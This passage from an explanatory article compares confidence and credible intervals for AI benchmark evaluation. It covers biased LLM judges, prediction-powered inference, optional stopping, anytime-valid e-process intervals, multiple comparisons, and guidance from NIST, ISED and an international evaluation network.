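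This protection makes intervals wider, especially for an evaluator who wants to generalize. To cover a wider population, Ye must add a second margin for the choice of items, which makes the interval about twice as wide as that of a leading large-sample method. The data also can give only a lower bound on the share of problems that a model could ever solve, because a problem with no successes in 100 runs may still have a small chance of success.

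### Bias from AI judges

When answers are too open-ended for automatic checking, evaluators often use another language model to grade them. Random grading errors act much like extra variation between runs. A consistent bias toward one model's answers is more serious, because it shifts the estimated difference by the same amount regardless of the benchmark's size.

Suppose that two models, A and B, are equally good, but the judge's bias adds four points to A's score. With 30 items, the standard error of the difference might be six points, and a 95% confidence interval would still contain the true difference of zero about 90% of the time. With 3,000 items, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, and the interval would almost never contain zero. A credible interval would fail in the same way, because the posterior would converge on a difference of four points as items were added.

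Arawjo found that statistical tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, even when the judge agrees closely with human graders. For numerical ratings, the risk was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect", probably because a small bias is easier to detect, and so to mistake for a real difference, when the judge makes little random error. In one demonstration, a judge with "substantial agreement" gave a strongly significant but false result, although the hypothetical researchers had combined several judges and checked them against two human raters.

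The correction that he recommends, prediction-powered inference, requires people to grade a random subset of the items. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}j_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(h_k-j_k)$$

where $j$ is the judge's value for the score difference on an item and $h$ is the human value. The first average uses all $N$ items, and the second uses the $n$ items that people graded to estimate the judge's bias. Arawjo's version also adjusts how much weight the judge receives.

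The number of human labels limits the precision. If $h-j$ has a standard deviation of 0.3, then with 25 labels the estimated bias has a standard error of six points, however many items the judge grades. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 labels. He advises against using a judge if the squared correlation between its scores and the human ones is below 0.2, and considers one worthwhile from about 0.4. Without human labels, neither a confidence interval nor a credible interval can account for the judge's bias, unless the evaluator supplies a prior for the bias from another source.

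Automatic graders can be wrong too. Zhou and colleagues used an online programming judge whose hidden tests may accept faulty programs. About 7% of the runs failed because they exceeded a time limit, and the same program might pass or fail depending on how busy the server was. Repeated runs capture some of this variation in timing, but not the errors that the tests always miss.

### One prompt and one version

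Evaluators usually test a model with one prompt, one set of software and one version of the model. All the results share those settings and so form a single cluster, and clustered standard errors shrink to zero when there is only one cluster. Running the benchmark 100 times with the same prompt would not show how much the score depends on the prompt.

An evaluator who wants to draw a conclusion about prompts in general has to sample several and treat them as another level of variation. Two or three prompts are better than one, but the interval still depends heavily on the prior. Zhou and colleagues tried two prompts and noted that with 99 problems they could not reliably detect an effect smaller than about five points.

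Changes over time are harder to handle. A provider may alter a model or the servers that run it without notice, so results from different days may come from different systems. Zhou and colleagues submitted all five runs of a problem in a single batch and did not know the order the provider processed them in, so they could not detect gradual drift from their data. Alternating runs of the two models over the same period helps if a change affects both equally. If A ran before an update to the testing software and B ran after it, the score difference includes the effect of the update, and no analysis of those results alone can separate that effect from the difference between the models.

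## What each interval allows an evaluator to claim

Whether a credible interval can replace a confidence interval depends on what "replace" means, even if the evaluation's items are independent, the grader makes no mistakes, and nothing changes between runs. "Replace" can mean that the two intervals have nearly the same endpoints, that the credible interval keeps the stated error rate, or that it supports the same claim.

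### Three senses of "replace"

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guidance post from Canada's industry department, gives 74% to 89% as the 95% confidence interval for a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The Wilson interval and the flat-prior credible interval both have these endpoints when rounded to the nearest percentage point, while the CLT interval runs from 76% to 90%. A reader therefore can't tell from the endpoints which method ISED used. But only the credible interval allows the evaluator to say there is a 95% probability that the true score lies between 74% and 89%, and only for someone who accepts the flat prior.

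Intervals with nearly equal endpoints can still differ in coverage. When a model gets 28 of 30 items right, the Wilson interval ends at 0.9815 and the flat-prior credible interval at 0.9796. Only the Wilson interval contains a true score of 0.98, which is the main reason its coverage at that score is about ten percentage points higher.

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem concerns the first two senses. As the sample grows, the endpoints of the two intervals converge and coverage approaches 95%, but a confidence interval is still not a probability statement about the true score. Some users don't need that statement. Arawjo chose his methods by their coverage in simulations, and his software labels all its intervals "confidence intervals", although he acknowledges that some are technically credible intervals.

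### The probability that one model is better

Many Bayesians favor the posterior mainly because it directly gives the probability that A is better than B, which is what people want to know. Bowyer and colleagues estimate this probability by the share of posterior draws in which A's true score is higher. In the running example, with one pseudo-count per cell, the probability is 97% that A is better and about 85% that it is better by more than five points. A company deciding whether to pay more for A can weigh these probabilities against the price, even though the 95% interval includes zero.

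The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.125 for the same data, but it does not give the probability that the models are equally good.

The same draws also give intervals for quantities other than a difference. Bowyer and colleagues use them for odds ratios and for the F1 score, which measures how well a classifier finds the positive cases without raising false alarms. If $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, then

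$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

If a classifier labels 30 items perfectly, ten of them positive, the bootstrap interval has zero width. With one pseudo-count for each of the four outcomes, the credible interval runs from 0.76 to 0.99.

Bowyer and colleagues compared their F1 intervals only with the bootstrap and a normal approximation, but a better frequentist method exists. $F_1=2J/(1+J)$, where $J$ is the share of true positives among the items that are not true negatives, so an evaluator can calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for $J$ and convert its endpoints. This method guarantees coverage of at least 95%, and for the perfect classifier it gives an interval of 0.82 to 1. The Bayesian interval's advantage here is convenience, because the same few lines of code work for almost any measure.

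Bayesians can also use earlier evidence. *Don't Pass@k* proposes using results from an older version of a model, or from the base model before fine-tuning, as the prior for a new one. Its formula gives each earlier run the same weight as a new one, which is risky if the model has changed. With 16 old runs per item at 70% and four new runs at 80%, the posterior mean is 70%, which shows no improvement over the old score. Bowyer and colleagues prefer flat priors, so that the benchmark results alone determine the interval.

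### Claims that do not depend on a prior

A confidence interval's error rate does not depend on what anyone believed before the test, if the sampling assumptions are true and the method has its stated coverage. This matters most when the evaluator has a stake in the result. Developers often evaluate their own systems, and ISED advises evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer.

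Suppose a developer's model and a rival disagree on six items and win three each. With a flat prior, the probability that the developer's model is better is 50%. If the developer adds results from an earlier internal test, in which its model won 10 of 12 disagreements, the probability rises to 97%, even though the models tied on the new benchmark. Readers who trust the internal test can accept this figure, but they have no reason to if they suspect the developer picked a favorable test.

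A Bayesian can reply that the developer should publish the counts so that readers can apply their own priors. This is good advice, but readers with different priors will get different intervals. A regulator or customer who needs one agreed standard may prefer a method with a known error rate.

Controlling that error rate can make a conclusion about as cautious as a skeptical prior would. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result by Altham on Fisher's exact test, the standard frequentist test for two independent proportions. The test's one-sided p-value equals the posterior probability that the trailing model is better, under a prior that adds one failure to the leader and one success to the other model. If A got 30 out of 30 and B got 26 out of 30 on different items, both calculations give 0.056, whereas flat priors give a posterior probability of 0.026.

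Frequentist claims also depend on the stopping rule, which readers often cannot check. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) points out that the stopping rule affects confidence intervals but changes the likelihood only by a constant factor. Readers can replace a prior they dislike, but they cannot tell from the results whether the developer kept adding items until its model was ahead.

### Stopping when the result looks decisive

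Suppose two models are equally good, so each discordant item is equally likely to favor either one, and an evaluator uses the paired credible interval with one pseudo-count per cell. If she checks the interval once, after 20 discordant items, it wrongly excludes zero 4.1% of the time. If she checks after every discordant item and stops as soon as the interval excludes zero, she reaches a false finding within 20 items 17.5% of the time. The interval's coverage when the true difference is zero therefore falls from about 96% to about 82%.

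The posterior does not depend on when the evaluator planned to stop. If A wins the first five disagreements, the flat prior gives a probability of $63/64$, or 98.4%, that A is better. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) traces this principle to George Barnard in the 1940s. The Bayesian statistician Leonard Savage recalled first thinking it "patently wrong" and later "patently right".

These two facts are compatible because they concern different averages. If the true share of disagreements that favor A were drawn at random from the flat prior, A would be better in 98.4% of the evaluations that began with five straight wins for A. The 17.5% applies when the share is exactly one half, a value to which the flat prior gives zero probability. The Bayesian answer is therefore reliable only if the prior is reasonable, and successive versions of one model may be much closer in ability than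 a flat prior suggests. *Safe Testing* (2019) notes more generally that the purely Bayesian approach relies on adequate beliefs.

Some default priors depend on the stopping rule, a further difficulty that *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) examines. The Jeffreys prior adds half a failure when the number of items is fixed, but none when the evaluator plans to stop at the tenth failure. An analyst who uses this prior therefore cannot ignore the planned stopping rule.

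A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on live users, have the same problem. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (Schultzberg and Frånberg, 2026) shows that under a flat prior, stopping when the posterior probability crosses a threshold gives exactly the same errors as repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test. Many commercial testing platforms work this way by default.

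Stopping at a chosen width is safer than stopping when zero is excluded, because the evaluator is not waiting for one model to win. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once a credible interval is narrow enough. In nine trials, it removed 57% to 97% of the planned attempts and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. This comparison with the full runs does not measure the intervals' coverage. Credible intervals for right-or-wrong scores are also narrowest near 0 and 1, so an unlucky run of failures can end a test too soon. To prevent this, the software multiplies the interval's width by five when the estimated score is below 0.01.

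### Intervals that stay valid at every look

Anytime-valid intervals restore the frequentist guarantee. With a 95% anytime-valid method, the probability that all the intervals produced during the test contain the true value is at least 95%, so the evaluator can stop whenever she likes.

*CELEUS* (2026) builds such intervals for language-model evaluations from e-processes, which work like a gambler's capital. For each candidate value of the score, the method starts with one unit of capital and bets against that candidate as results arrive. If the candidate is the true value, the bets are fair, and the capital has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The interval contains every candidate against which the capital has not yet reached 20.

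Some Bayesian calculations have the same property. For discordant items, the Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the results, here a flat prior on the share that favor A and a share of exactly one half:

$$BF=\frac{2^{\,b+c}\;b!\;c!}{(b+c+1)!}$$

If the models are equally good, this quantity is an e-process, so an evaluator who reports a difference only when it reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever reporting a false one, however often she checks. In the running example it is only 3.2. Being able to check at any time means she needs more data to report a difference. If every discordant item favored the same model, she would need eight of them, compared with five for the ordinary credible interval with the same prior.

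CELEUS reduces this cost by using a cheaper model's predictions to choose which items to grade. In its experiments, it reached the target precision with 54% to 62% fewer graded items than the methods it was compared with. However, those savings come from grading part of a large pool. To generalize from the pool to a wider population, CELEUS must widen the interval by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha_2)}{2N}}$$

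on each side, where $N$ is the size of the pool and $\alpha_2$ is the share of the error rate set aside for this step. With $\alpha_2=0.025$, this is 2.7 points for 3,000 items and 27 points for 30. For a paired score difference, which can run from −1 to 1, both figures double. On a 30-item benchmark, the interval would be almost useless even after the evaluator had graded every item.

### Comparing many models

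Ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten are equally good and the evaluator uses a 95% interval for each pair's score difference, about two intervals will wrongly exclude zero on average. With large samples and equal standard errors, at least one will do so 63% of the time. Flat-prior credible intervals have the same error rate because they are the same as the confidence intervals in that setting.

The simplest frequentist remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate among the 45 comparisons. Each interval then extends 3.26 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96, which makes it about two-thirds wider. Arawjo's software uses a slightly less strict correction for its intervals and puts statistically indistinguishable models in the same band. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) accounts for both multiple comparisons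 and repeated looks. Its method limits the probability of any false ranking at every stage, but only for performance on the benchmark's own items.

A Bayesian can instead make the correction through the prior, using a hierarchical model that pulls the scores together if the AI models seem similar. Schultzberg and Frånberg describe a version for A/B tests that uses past experiments to estimate how often a real difference exists. They recommend at least 200 past experiments, which few evaluators have for comparable benchmarks.

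The share of reported differences that are false depends on how often the compared systems really differ, as well as on power and the false-positive rate. If 30% of comparisons involve a real difference, the false-positive rate is 5% and the power is 85%, then about 12% of reported differences are false. The better paired methods had about 25% power in Arawjo's simulations of small benchmarks. At that power, with the other two rates unchanged, 32% of reported differences would be false.

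### Overlapping intervals

*Don't Pass@k* advises evaluators not to declare a winner when the two models' credible intervals overlap. For independent scores with equal standard errors $s$, two 95% intervals are separate only if the scores differ by more than $2\times1.96\,s=3.92\,s$. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt2\,s$, so the rule requires

$$z=\frac{3.92}{\sqrt2}\approx2.77$$

Requiring two 95% intervals not to overlap corresponds to requiring a p-value below about 0.006, which is much stricter than 0.05. If a 5% test had an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, this overlap rule would detect it only about half the time. To match a 5% test, the evaluator would have to compare 83% intervals.

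Suppose two models answer separate sets of 100 questions and get 80 and 91 right. Their CLT intervals, 72% to 88% and 85% to 97%, overlap, but the interval for the difference runs from 1 to 21 points and excludes zero.

The rule is stricter still when both models attempt the same items. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the intervals stop overlapping only at $z=3.92$, or a p-value of about 0.0001. This objection is weaker in the framework of *Don't Pass@k*, which treats the items as fixed. Only randomness between runs remains, and pairing cannot remove it if the two models' runs are independent.

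The same paper gives a direct test of the difference, in which $z=1.645$ corresponds to 95% confidence in the ranking. An evaluator could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same scores, depending on whether they used the overlap rule or the direct test. The overlap rule is about as strict as a Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons, so it may suit a short leaderboard, but only by coincidence. An interval for the difference, corrected for the actual number of comparisons, is better.

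### What official guidance asks for

The US standards agency, NIST, published two documents on AI benchmarks in early 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sets out draft voluntary practices. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) is about the assumptions behind those intervals. It distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and compared simple averages with regression models that estimate each question's difficulty. The regression models gave narrower intervals for general accuracy but needed more assumptions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work,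 presents the results as 95% confidence intervals. But NIST mainly asks evaluators to state their statistical model and disclose its assumptions, which they can do with confidence or credible intervals. Arawjo adds that Keller and colleagues consider any frequentist method of limited use on very small benchmarks.

ISED proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations and does not mention credible intervals. It describes a confidence interval as the range of scores to expect if the evaluation were repeated with similar questions. This is not quite right for confidence or credible intervals, because the repeat's score has its own sampling error and would fall inside the first 95% interval only about 83% of the time. ISED also treats overlapping intervals as showing no clear difference between models.

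*Best Practice* (2026) accepts "standard errors, confidence intervals, or credible intervals" without ranking them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the US, the UK and Canada, wrote it for third-party evaluators. It recommends using power analysis to choose the number of items where possible, and its glossary describes preregistration as best practice. Preregistering the prior, the stopping rule and the list of comparisons makes either kind of interval easier to trust.
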